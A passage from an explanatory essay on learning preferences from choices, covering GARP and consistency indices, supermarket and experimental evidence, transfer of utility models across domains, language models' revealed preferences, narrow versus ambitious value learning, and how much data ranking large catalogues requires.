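With €5 she can't afford either of her earlier bundles, so nothing she buys can contradict her earlier purchases. With €8 she can easily afford both, but only the most lopsided purchases would have been affordable in the earlier weeks. More purchases at varied prices would tighten the bounds. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, use Beigman and Vohra's result that a learner can approximate a buyer's demand from a sample of purchases if the limit on how sharply that demand responds to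 income is known. Without some kind of restriction, the guarantee fails.

### When almost any behaviour passes

A record that satisfies GARP is informative only if it could easily have failed to. Suppose Ines has €10 at prices (1, 2), and a year later has €12 at prices (1.10, 2). She can still afford everything she could afford in the first year, and every bundle that uses up the €12 would have been too expensive before. One budget contains the other, so no pair of purchases could violate GARP. This is common in household surveys, where incomes vary far more than relative prices. If her spending stays the same and prices barely move, the budgets cross and she can contradict herself, but each contradiction involves only a few cents.

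Adding goods also weakens the test, even when prices move a lot. Suppose half the goods in a shop cost €1 in the first week and €2 in the second, and the other half cost €2 and then €1. Ines spends the same total both weeks. Her purchases contradict each other only if, in both weeks, she spends at most a third of her money on the goods that are cheap that week. The table shows how often a shopper would do this if she divided her money at random, with every division equally likely.

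| Number of goods | Random pairs of purchases that violate GARP |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0.4% |

With two goods, a random shopper often spends most of her money on the expensive one. With 20 goods, she spreads her money out, usually spending about half of it on the cheap goods and rarely less than a third.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that this pattern is general. They consider every possible way of dividing the money on each occasion and measure the share that satisfies GARP. In their example with two budgets, this share is 82% with two goods and 95% with three. For a fixed number of purchases and K goods, it is at least 1 − C·exp(−cK), where C is the number of possible cycles among the purchases and c depends on how much prices vary.

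The proof follows the same logic as the example. Every cycle must contain at least one step between two purchases where the goods were, on an unweighted average, more expensive at the purchase earlier in the chain. That step reveals a preference only if the later bundle was still affordable at the earlier purchase's prices, so the shopper must have concentrated her later spending on the goods that were cheaper at those prices. With many goods, only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to divide her spending are that lopsided. The theorem assumes that price ratios stay within fixed limits and that price differences do not vanish as goods are added.

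The result is surprising because more goods make a shopper's problem harder. She may well make more mistakes, but GARP can't detect them. In simulations calibrated to supermarket data, Crawford and Tian also found that the effect is large in practice. The changes to data collection and experimental design that they examined slow the loss but don't prevent it.

### How consistent are people in experiments?

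A record of purchases either passes GARP or fails it, and one careless purchase among hundreds is enough to fail. Economists have therefore devised several indices of how badly a record fails. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four, which we can apply to Ines's contradictory purchases.

| Index | What it measures | Ines's score |
|---|---|---|
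| Critical cost efficiency index | The largest fraction of each budget at which every violation disappears | 0.80 |
| Houtman–Maks index | The largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other | 50% |
| Money pump index | What a trader could extract by exploiting a violation, as a share of spending | 20% |
| Minimum cost index | The cheapest way to break every cycle by ignoring some revealed preferences, as a share of spending | 10% |

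In the money pump, a trader buys (2, 4) for €8 when prices are (2, 1) and sells it to Ines for €10 when they are (1, 2). The trader also buys (4, 2) for €8 when prices are (1, 2) and sells it to her for €10 when they are (2, 1), making €4 in total from the €20 she spends.

Economists most often use the efficiency index, where 1 means no violations. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured it for 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person divided points between a blue and a red account 25 times. The exchange rate between the accounts and the size of the budget varied at random. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts, each equally likely, and paid €0.25 per point in that account. Points in the two accounts are therefore like two goods with different prices.

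The average score was 0.881, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. About 23% of participants had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold that Varian suggested for treating someone as a utility maximiser. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random from such budgets. All of them violated GARP, their average score was 0.659, and only about 5% scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. The test is strict because it uses two goods and 25 budgets that cross often, so these results are good evidence that most people's choices were far from random.

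But a person can choose badly and still get a high score. Someone who always puts everything into the blue account scores a perfect 1, even when the other account offers an equal chance of more money because its points are cheaper. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. The average score fell to 0.733.

They also found that people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after accounting for income, education and other characteristics. They take this as a sign that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions in other areas of life too. The evidence is a correlation, and the main estimate comes from only 517 households.

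### Supermarket records

Experimenters can choose budgets that cross, but supermarkets set prices for other reasons. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, studied two years of food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city. They treated all package sizes of a brand within a food category as one product. They also added up each household's purchases over four-week periods, because people stock up when something is cheap. This gave 26 four-week totals per household.

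Twenty-six purchases can form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. Fast algorithms can check whether any violation exists without listing every cycle, but calculating the money pump for each one is infeasible, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of two, three or four purchases. They found violations in 396 households. In 395 of these, two purchases contradicted each other directly, and the remaining household had violations only in cycles of three or four purchases.

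Most violations were small. A typical money pump was worth about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. Errors in the recorded prices could explain violations of this size, since the data contain shelf prices and some shoppers used coupons. When the researchers assumed that the price errors were as large as the variation in coupon discounts, they couldn't reject utility maximisation for any household. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the test's design makes it reject too rarely. It rejected utility maximisation for about 5% of the violations only when they assumed errors a fifth as large.

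The study also assumes that what a household buys besides food affects its food purchases only through the money left over. If a new freezer changes how much ice cream a family wants, the family can violate GARP without being inconsistent.

The researchers then replaced the real purchases with random ones on the same budgets. Only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP. This fits Crawford and Tian's theorem, but real households failed about a hundred times as often as simulated ones. A likely reason is that the simulated households spread their money over all the products, while real ones buy a few brands each month and then switch. Purchases concentrated in this way can contradict each other. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random shopping is a poor benchmark for irrationality, since there are many ways to be irrational.

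The simulation still matters for a learner because more than 99% of the random records were consistent with some utility function. Before seeing any purchases, a learner who assumed only that a household maximises utility could have ruled out almost nothing. Models that predict supermarket baskets have to assume much more than that.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who choose consistently in an experiment also do so when they shop, using 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, grouped by month, and gave the same people 22 choices between two accounts, much like those in the Dutch experiment. Consistency in the supermarket was uncorrelated with consistency in the experiment on all four indices, which suggests that a quick experiment can't show whose purchases a utility function will describe well.

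The type of goods doesn't fully explain this. When another 302 customers made choices about risk, sharing money and food in experiments, their scores were moderately correlated across the three tasks. Within the supermarket, correlations between food categories and between time periods were generally low. The researchers found that supermarket choices were more random, and that season, time of day and discounts affected how consistent they were.

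Some of the inconsistency may come from how they measured prices. They treated meat as one good, priced at the average each person paid per kilo. A customer who switched from mince to steak would appear to face a higher price for meat, even though no shop prices had changed. Even so, the result counts against the idea that consistency is a single ability that people carry from one setting to another.

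### Testing language models

People get tired of answering budget questions, but a researcher can easily put thousands of them to a language model. Andrews proposes using such questions in training. A program invents prices and budgets, the model divides each budget among the goods, and the program calculates the efficiency index of its answers. Training then penalises the model by 1 minus the index. The penalty needs no human ratings, because the program compares the model's answers only with one another, and the calculation is fast even for large sets of choices. Similar penalties could make a model's probability estimates consistent with each other, or its choices under uncertainty consistent with a single set of beliefs and a single utility function.

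The paper describes the idea but doesn't train a model on it. There may be little to gain in simple cases. Andrews cites tests by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, divided budgets between two goods and scored more than 0.997 on average, better than people in comparable experiments. Andrews suggests that the penalty may matter more with many goods and many more budgets. Crawford and Tian's theorem shows that extra goods alone would make it matter less, so any increase would have to come from the extra budgets. Andrews also suggests that a tester could use a second model to search for budgets on which the first is likely to contradict itself.

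A model that divides every budget equally between the goods would have a penalty of zero, since those choices maximise the product of the quantities. Training could therefore remove contradictions by teaching the model a crude rule instead of sensible preferences. Under the proposal, the model must be consistent only while it plays one assigned role, such as a shopper or an investor, and it would also be penalised for changing its answer when the same problem is reworded. Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible goals, and that developers would need other training signals to prevent this.

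## How well do learned utilities predict inside a narrow domain, and outside it?

Consistent choices are useful to a learner only if they help it predict new ones. Learned utilities do fairly well on the easiest test, which is to learn from a few choices of one kind and then predict more of the same kind.

### Predicting choices between lotteries

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of telling an AI system what a person wants. The 267 participants, all US adults, first chose one money lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and finally chose from 13 new pairs themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, saw a person's first 13 choices, and another saw only the written instructions. Both predicted the 13 new choices. Either copy's predictions could determine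 the person's bonus, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

| What the AI model knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average prize, so almost everyone made the same choice, and those choices carried little information about the individual.

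The first row is a baseline for the last one. A model with no information about a person already predicted 65% of their choices, and adding the 13 choices raised this by nine percentage points, so most of the accuracy came from what people have in common. With those choices, the model predicted about 99% of the easy pairs correctly and about 70% of the others. A standard economic model, which describes each person by a single number for how much they dislike risk and adds logit noise, did just as well, with 75%.

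People's instructions did worse mainly because people find their preferences hard to describe. When Claude wrote a description from the same 13 choices, another copy of Claude that saw only this description predicted 73% of choices correctly. Claude's descriptions were also more than six times as long as the participants'.

Choices had the greatest advantage over instructions for people whose choices no average-utility rule can explain. Someone might take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but then take a 20% chance of the larger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both chances by four, which can't change the preference of someone who values each lottery by its average utility. The experiment had four places where such a reversal could appear. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the instructions and 2.6 points for the choices.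 Among people with no reversals, the two methods did about equally well.

Choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of people, and instructions predicted better for 28%. People were poor at judging which group they belonged to. Leaving out ties, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate agent, which is not clearly better than guessing. The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model.

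The new pairs closely resembled the old ones. Ellis and Huang made two of them by multiplying the stakes by ten, and the others by changing the prizes and chances in the same kinds of question. The 74% therefore applies to a very narrow domain.

### Forecasting a new railway

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was building an electric railway called Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). The official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of journeys to work. The economist Daniel McFadden, who had turned the logit model into a practical forecasting tool, saw BART as a severe test of the model because nobody had yet been able to choose the railway.

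*The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) describes how the forecast worked. McFadden's team surveyed commuters before the railway opened and fitted a logit model to how they travelled at the time. In 1975, with the trains running, the team interviewed the same people again. The model could score a railway that didn't exist yet because it described each way of travelling by features such as its cost and waiting time. A utility function over labels couldn't have done this, for the same reason that Ines's ranking of five lunches can't place dumplings.

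| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

BART's own forecast was far off. ACCESS Magazine (2016) gives it as 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the 131,400 who actually rode.

The famous BART figure is the most accurate of the four, so on its own it makes the method look too good. The model overestimated bus use by more than a fifth and put about 4% of commuters in the wrong row. These figures are shares of a whole population, in which mistakes about individuals can cancel out. If the model expects one commuter to take the train and another to drive, and they do the opposite, the totals are still correct. McFadden admits that the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because the model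 overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station.

Even so, the forecast is good evidence that a learned utility function can predict choices that include a new option when little else changes. The commuters, the city and the purpose of the journey stayed the same.

### Moving a model to new people and new lotteries

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, studied what happens when more than one option changes. They gathered data on 44 groups of participants from 14 published papers. The participants had given certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money a person considers just as good as the lottery. If Ines would swap an even chance of $10 or nothing for $3 but no less, her certainty equivalent is $3.

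Andrews and colleagues treat each group as a separate domain. In the usual, broader sense, all 44 groups belong to one domain, choices about money lotteries, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

They compared economic models with flexible machine learning methods. The simplest economic model is expected utility, which values a lottery by the average utility of its prizes and has one parameter for attitude to risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four. It treats gains and losses differently and lets people misjudge probabilities, so that a lottery with prizes z₁ and z₂ and a probability p of the first is worth

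w(p)·v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))·v(z₂),

where v is the value of money and w is the distorted probability. The main flexible method was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into small groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the top prize is above $20, and predicts the average answer in each group. It assumes nothing about how people think about risk.

Andrews and colleagues trained the methods on some of a group's answers and tested them on the rest of that group's answers. The flexible methods predicted best in 38 of the 44 groups, but by a small margin. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

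They then measured how well each method transfers:

1. Fit the method to the answers of one group.
2. Use it, unchanged, to predict the answers of a second group. The typical size of its mistakes, in dollars, is the transfer error.
3. Fit every method directly to the second group and find the smallest error that any of them achieves there.
4. Divide the transfer error by this smallest error. The result is the normalised transfer error.

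Suppose we fit prospect theory to the answers of a group in Paris, and its predictions for a group in Lima are off by $6, while the best method fitted to the Lima answers is off by $4. The normalised transfer error is 6/4 = 1.5. A score of 1 would mean that prospect theory fitted in Paris predicted the Lima answers as well as the best method fitted in Lima. We divide by the best method's error because some groups give such varied answers that every method predicts them badly.

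Across all 1,892 (44 × 43) ways to pick a training group and a test group, the middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods sometimes transfer almost perfectly, but the forest's bad cases are much worse. Andrews and colleagues prove that these ranges have at least an 81% chance of containing the score for a new pair of groups, if the new groups come from the same population of experiments as the old ones.

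The flexible methods, such as the forest, fell behind only when the lotteries changed along with the people. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in 30 countries, and all but one of them valued the same 27 lotteries. Among these 30 groups, the ranges of transfer error were practically the same for all methods. This mostly contradicts the explanation that the forest learns quirks of one group that other groups don't share.

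A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose a group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility can fit this answer exactly with the right level of risk aversion, and a decision tree can fit it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both methods still predict $3 and are off by $1. A third group values a different lottery, with a 10% chance of $20 and otherwise $10, at $11. Expected utility predicts slightly less than $11 because it calculates a lottery's value from its prizes and their probabilities. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery always pays at least $10.

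Economic models can still transfer poorly in absolute terms. In one pair out of 20, prospect theory's error was more than 2.6 times the best achievable error, even though all the experiments asked people to price two-prize lotteries. The gap between the methods narrowed when they learned from three groups instead of one, so a flexible learner with enough varied data might catch up.

As with GARP and supermarket purchases, a good fit within a domain means little if the model could have fitted almost anything (Liang 2025, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*). One check is to generate random patterns of answers and measure how closely the model can match them. A score of 0 means it matches every pattern perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than a naive baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 for two-prize lotteries, so its success there is weak evidence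 that it describes how people decide. Lotteries with more prizes would be a harder test.

A model can also look more accurate than it is because of the problems researchers choose to test it on. Liang describes a simple model of how people play games, in which each player assumes the opponent picks at random. It predicted play in existing experiments very well. Liang and a colleague then trained an algorithm to find games where the model would probably fail, and asked people to play them. The model predicted their play badly, even though their play followed regular patterns that another model could explain.

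### Does one person's caution carry over?

The transfer tests above compare groups, but a learner is usually used to predict one person's choices. If Ines were equally cautious in every domain, a learner could measure her caution from her choice of dental insurance and then predict how she will invest her pension.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, say it is well known that people's risk preferences are not consistent across all domains, but one study they cite found some consistency between similar choices. In 2012, the economist Liran Einav and colleagues compared employees' choices of five kinds of workplace insurance and one retirement investment. People who chose generous cover of one kind tended to choose generous cover of the others, but the link between insurance and investment choices was considerably weaker. A single level of caution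 could explain all six choices for at most about 30% of the employees. Ines's choice of dental insurance would therefore help predict her choice of health insurance, but would be a poor guide to her pension choice.

Insurance choices are also harder to learn from than lottery choices because the probabilities aren't stated. Ines may buy the expensive dental plan because she is cautious, or because she has bad teeth and expects to need it. If her bad teeth are the reason, a learner without data on her expected dental needs will attribute the purchase to caution and predict that she will invest far more cautiously than she does.

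### Language models as choosers

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions and vary one detail at a time, which makes it easier to see where a learned utility function stops working. In some models they can also look at the utilities directly. A language model scores every possible next word or symbol and, at the standard setting, chooses each with probability proportional to exp(score). Buchanan and Foster point out that this is exactly the logit model. When a language model has to answer "A" or "B", the scores of the two letters act as its utilities for the options.

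Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They fitted the utility function

V = μ − β·(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. This difference matters in practice. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The fitted utilities imply that the least cautious model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B), would take the second, and the most cautious, Mistral's Ministral 3, would take the first.

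Within this task the rankings were quite stable. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. In sets of three portfolios, the third comparison agreed with the first two between 86% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. But when offered two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models put over 95% of the probability on one of the two positions. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both others also changed every model's odds between those two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable but their strength is not. A learner that needs only the ranking can do well by averaging over both positions, except when two options are nearly tied.

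Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four language models descriptions of patients and asked them to decide that the patient had the disease, decide that the patient didn't, or pass the case to someone else. They separately asked each model how likely the disease was. From the decisions and these probabilities, they could work out how each model weighed a missed disease against a false alarm and against passing the case on.

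The weights estimated from choices matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model, while the weights the models described matched only 24% to 60%. Estimates from choices also did better than descriptions for people in the lottery experiment, but the gap was wider for most of the models. However, the 61–82% range measures fit rather than prediction of new decisions, because Yamin and colleagues calculated it on the same decisions they had used to estimate the weights.

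Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the weights still predicted behaviour after they added the true probability of disease to the prompt. This should improve a model's beliefs without changing its preferences. If the weights had stayed the same, a learner could have predicted how much each model's decisions would improve. But the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26, so models predicted to improve more tended to improve less. The models had become more decisive, as if they were now more averse to passing a case on. Estimating new weights from the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75. A utility function described each version of the task reasonably well, but adding one sentence to the prompt changed which function fitted.

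In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of everyday work tasks and made them start on the one they picked. Each choice therefore had a real consequence, unlike choices between the 500 hypothetical events in *Utility Engineering*. In one experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In another they chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of paid work.

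The models had strong preferences among questions. They tended to choose explaining concepts over recommending products, making ethical judgments or answering when the honest answer would be unwelcome. Different models largely agreed, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 across types of question. For professional tasks, the correlations were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, and about zero for a few pairs of models. A ranking learned from one model therefore predicts another model's choices among questions fairly well, but predicts its choices among professional tasks much less well.

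More capable models also had more consistent preferences, at least for questions. There, the correlation between capability and how often choices formed a cycle was −0.67. Some of this reflects position bias, since a model that keeps picking the first option will often contradict itself. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks. Only 13 models were left for professional tasks, so −0.25 could easily be chance.

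### Why narrow domains are easier

Learned utilities worked best for similar lotteries, journeys to work, and portfolios described by two numbers each. These domains share several features that others, such as a household's whole spending, lack.

Narrow domains offer few options, or options close to ones the learner has already seen. After ten days, the learner could have watched Ines choose from every pair of lunches. The options also vary in the same few ways. Any two-prize lottery consists of two amounts and a probability, so 13 choices are enough to estimate one number for a person's attitude to risk and apply it to a lottery that person has never seen. That number would be little help in predicting a choice between two holidays.

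Fitted utilities also lack a natural scale, unlike prizes in dollars, which can be added up and compared. Koyejo notes that this does no harm within one context, but that a learner has to put utilities on a common scale before it can compare different datasets. In the portfolio experiment, an improvement worth one percentage point of return raises the log odds of choosing a portfolio by 1.48 in Google's Gemma 4 and by 0.04 in Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B). Gemma may only choose less randomly, so the raw scores don't show that its preference for money is nearly 40 times as strong.

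The same mistake is possible with one person. Suppose Ines's utility for curry is 1.39 higher than for pasta, and her utility for the train is 1.39 higher than for the bus. Each gap means that she chooses the better option on 80% of days. But her mood may affect her choice of lunch far more than her choice of transport, so the equal gaps don't show whether she would give up the train to keep the curry. Only choices that trade one against the other could show that.

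A narrow domain usually has a fixed purpose. Ines takes the train to get to work on time, and she buys lunch to eat it herself. If she ordered for a visiting colleague from the same menu, her own ranking might predict the order badly. People may also make the learner's task easier by treating each domain separately when they decide, a habit psychologists call choice bracketing.

Choices in a narrow domain are easier to predict when some features of the options stay constant, but the learner then can't find out how utility depends on those features. If every canteen lunch costs €6, the learner can predict Ines's choices for a year without discovering whether she cares about price. If the curry then goes up to €9, the learner has no basis for predicting whether she will still choose it, and its high accuracy until then would not have revealed the problem.

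### Narrow and ambitious value learning

AI alignment researchers disagree about how far a learner should try to go beyond such domains. In 2015 one of them, Paul Christiano, distinguished narrow from ambitious value learning. A narrow learner works out someone's goal in a particular task, such as fixing a software bug, and the ordinary wishes that go with it, such as not creating new bugs. An ambitious learner tries to work out what the person wants overall, including in situations that nobody has faced yet, well enough for an AI system to act on the answer without further guidance.

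The evidence on prediction mostly favours the narrow approach. From a handful of choices, a learner can pick up something useful about a person's next choices of the same kind, and the person can see and correct many of its mistakes. This approach doesn't require settling what she would want after long reflection, or how to compare unrelated things such as her lunch and her pension. Christiano also argued that people's everyday aims include staying informed and in control, so an AI system that learned only these aims would still help people supervise it and change their minds later.

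The first reason to learn preferences beyond a narrow domain is that tasks rarely stay within one. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. An agent that learns only her taste in flights could avoid this mistake by studying her past bookings. But suppose the cheapest sensible flight lands the day after her sister's wedding. The agent would book it, because no record of flights shows how much the wedding matters to her. Buchanan and Foster point out more generally that someone who delegates decisions to a language model can't specify her preferences for every unforeseen case. An agent that does more on its own will meet such cases more often with nobody watching.

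A defender of narrow learning can reply that the agent should ask when a decision affects something it hasn't learned about. This would be much easier to build than a complete account of what the traveller wants, but the agent would need to detect which decisions those are. Asking also takes time, and an agent that asks about everything saves its user no work.

The ambitious approach is harder because it needs utilities that are accurate even in domains where the learner has seen no choices, and that share one scale, so that the wedding can be weighed against the fare. The transfer results make this look difficult, since errors could more than double when predictions were transferred from one experiment to another, even though both asked people to price the same simple kind of lottery. Besides choices, an ambitious learner could also use what people say and general knowledge about human life.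 That kind of knowledge was enough to predict 65% of choices between lotteries, but economists have studied such choices for decades.

Measurements like those of Andrews and colleagues could at least show how far a particular learner can be trusted outside the domains it was trained on. A developer would collect choices from many domains, train the learner on some of them, measure its errors on the others, and use those errors to estimate how well it will predict in a new domain. The estimate is reliable only if the new domain resembles those already tested. Andrews and colleagues note that their basic method doesn't cover the BART forecast, because the world after a new railway opens is not a random draw from the world before it. To estimate the error in such a forecast, they would need records of many earlier forecasts of the same kind and their outcomes.

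## How much more data is needed as the catalogue grows?

An agent that handles more of someone's life will encounter far more options than a canteen can offer. To see how much more data these options require, we can first count the comparisons needed to rank a list exactly. As in the seven-day method for Ines, we assume that the person never makes a mistake and that the learner chooses each pair to compare. Ranking n options then takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

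| Options | Possible pairs | Minimum comparisons | Time at ten seconds each, without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 70 seconds |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 1.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 118,000 | 14 days |
| 33,248 | 553 million | 451,000 | 52 days |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 18.5 million | Nearly 6 years |

The fourth row describes a realistic shop. The average American supermarket carried 33,248 items in 2025, according to *Food Industry Facts* by FMI, a US trade association for food retailers.

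The number of comparisons grows only a little faster than the list, from about 5 per option for 100 options to about 18 per option for a million. Ordinary sorting methods come within about 5% of the minimum for the three longest lists, so the times are realistic for someone who never gets tired. A company could collect 18.5 million answers in a day by asking enough customers, but the answers would show how its customers rank the products on average, which may not be how Ines ranks them.

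### Counting bundles

People rarely buy one thing at a time. If a shop sells 100 goods and Ines can take or leave each of them, she has 2¹⁰⁰ possible bundles, or about 10³⁰. A computer that scored a billion bundles a second would need about 40 trillion years to score them all. Each additional good doubles the number of bundles. The average supermarket stocks 33,248 products, so the number of possible bundles has 10,009 digits. Limiting baskets to exactly ten different products still leaves about 4.5 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

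The learner can infer some of these comparisons without asking. If Ines always prefers more to less, she prefers rice with lentils to rice alone. But this rule can't rank two bundles unless one contains the other. The 100 goods can form about 10²⁹ bundles of exactly 50, and none of these contains another, so a learner that assumes only that more is better would still have to rank all of them by asking.

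### Learning from a sample

A learner that predicts 90% of choices correctly is often good enough, even if it can't rank a million options exactly. Learning theory, a branch of computer science, can be used to calculate how much data such a learner needs. The calculation starts with how many choices a theory can fit, whatever those choices turn out to be.

Suppose a learner wants to test the theory that Ines has a ranking of the five lunches, and offers her four choices: curry or pasta, pasta or soup, soup or salad, and salad or fish pie. She can answer in 16 ways, and each fits some ranking, so this test could not refute the theory. If the learner adds a fifth choice, curry or fish pie, the pairs form a loop, so her answers could form a cycle, which no ranking fits.

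The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of a theory is the largest number of yes-or-no questions for which the theory can fit every possible pattern of answers. For rankings of n options it is n − 1. El-Yaniv and Yanay (2013), in *Semantic Sort*, give a short proof, which they credit to Radinsky and Ailon:

1. Draw a dot for each option and a line for each question. An answer turns the line into an arrow from the winner to the loser.
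2. If the lines form no loop, the arrows can't form a cycle, whichever way they point. Some ranking therefore fits any pattern of answers. A chain through all n options has n − 1 lines and no loop, so the dimension is at least n − 1.
3. Any n lines between n dots must contain a loop. The person could answer so that the arrows run all the way round it, and no ranking fits those answers. So the dimension is at most n − 1.

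Assuming transitivity greatly lowers the dimension. El-Yaniv and Yanay also consider a theory without this assumption, in which the preference in each pair can go either way regardless of the others. Its dimension is the number of pairs, which for 10,000 options is about 50 million, compared with 9,999 under transitivity.

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, explain the idea with a theorist, Alice, who wants to convince a sceptical journal editor, Bob. Alice can choose the questions she asks her subject but can't tamper with the answers. If her theory is that people rank 10,000 products, she can ask 9,999 questions with no risk of being proved wrong, so Bob should be unimpressed when the answers fit. If there are infinitely many products that vary continuously, she can ask any number of questions without using the same product twice.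 Some ranking will fit whatever the subject says, so the dimension is infinite and no amount of evidence of this kind should satisfy Bob.

The same number determines how much data a learner needs. Suppose choice problems arrive at random from some fixed source, the person answers them without slips, and the learner wants to predict at least a share 1 − ε of future problems from that source correctly. It also accepts a probability δ that its sample will be so unrepresentative that it misses this target. If the dimension is D, the number of choices it needs is of the order of

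(D + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If D is infinite, no finite number of choices is enough for every source of problems. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it is a better guide to growth than to exact amounts. With 90% accuracy and 95% confidence, it gives about 1,000 choices for 100 options, 100,000 for 10,000 options and 10 million for a million. A catalogue ten times as large requires ten times as much data. For the longer lists, these figures are tiny fractions of all possible pairs. But a learner free to choose its comparisons could find the exact ranking of 10,000 options with about as many.

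The catalogue can grow quickly when each option is a combination of items. El-Yaniv and Yanay's program learns which of two pairs of words a person finds more closely related. Each option is a pair, so a vocabulary of 1,000 words makes 499,500 options. El-Yaniv and Yanay estimate that a commercial system covering thousands of terms would need millions of human judgments.

### What 98% accuracy leaves out

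Ailon (2010) studied the harder case where some answers contradict each other in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*. If pairs are chosen at random, guaranteeing a ranking of n options that gets at most μn² more pairs wrong than the best possible ranking requires on the order of (n log n)/μ² answers.

A ranking that gets few pairs wrong can still put individual options far from their correct places. Suppose a learned ranking of 10,000 products gets 98% of all pairs right. The wrong 2% are about a million pairs, and an inequality that Ailon uses implies that the average product is between 100 and 200 places from its correct place. Most random pairs are easy because the two products are far apart in the ranking. But a shop puts similar products next to each other, and the learner may do little better than guessing on products ranked close together.

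If every product has to be within a few places of its correct position, the guarantee for random pairs requires almost every pair. Ailon's algorithm avoids this by choosing each question based on earlier answers. The number of answers it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of products, and its ranking contradicts at most 1 + ε times as many answers as the best possible ranking. A learner that works from receipts can't use this method because it can't choose the questions.

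### Why purchases can leave everything open

The previous results are about choices between two options. A purchase at given prices reveals more, because it rules out all the alternatives the buyer could have afforded. Even so, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2006 that no finite number of purchases is enough without further assumptions. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) explain in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* that this holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Beigman and Vohra's proof uses the fat-shattering dimension, a version of VC dimension for predicting quantities that counts only answers differing by at least some fixed amount. This dimension is infinite for the class of all increasing utility functions.

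An example with two goods shows why. Suppose the prices of rice and lentils never change, and each week Ines has a different amount of money, between €10 and €20, which she spends entirely on rice or entirely on lentils. Every smaller budget lies inside every larger one, so no two of her purchases can contradict each other. If the amounts go up in one-cent steps, there are 1,001 possible budgets, and all 2¹⁰⁰¹ patterns of rice and lentils fit some utility function. By Afriat's theorem, this is still true if the learner considers only concave functions. Smaller steps give as many budgets as we like, and her choice at each is still unconstrained by the others. A learner could watch a thousand purchases and still be unable to predict what Ines will buy with an amount she hasn't had before.

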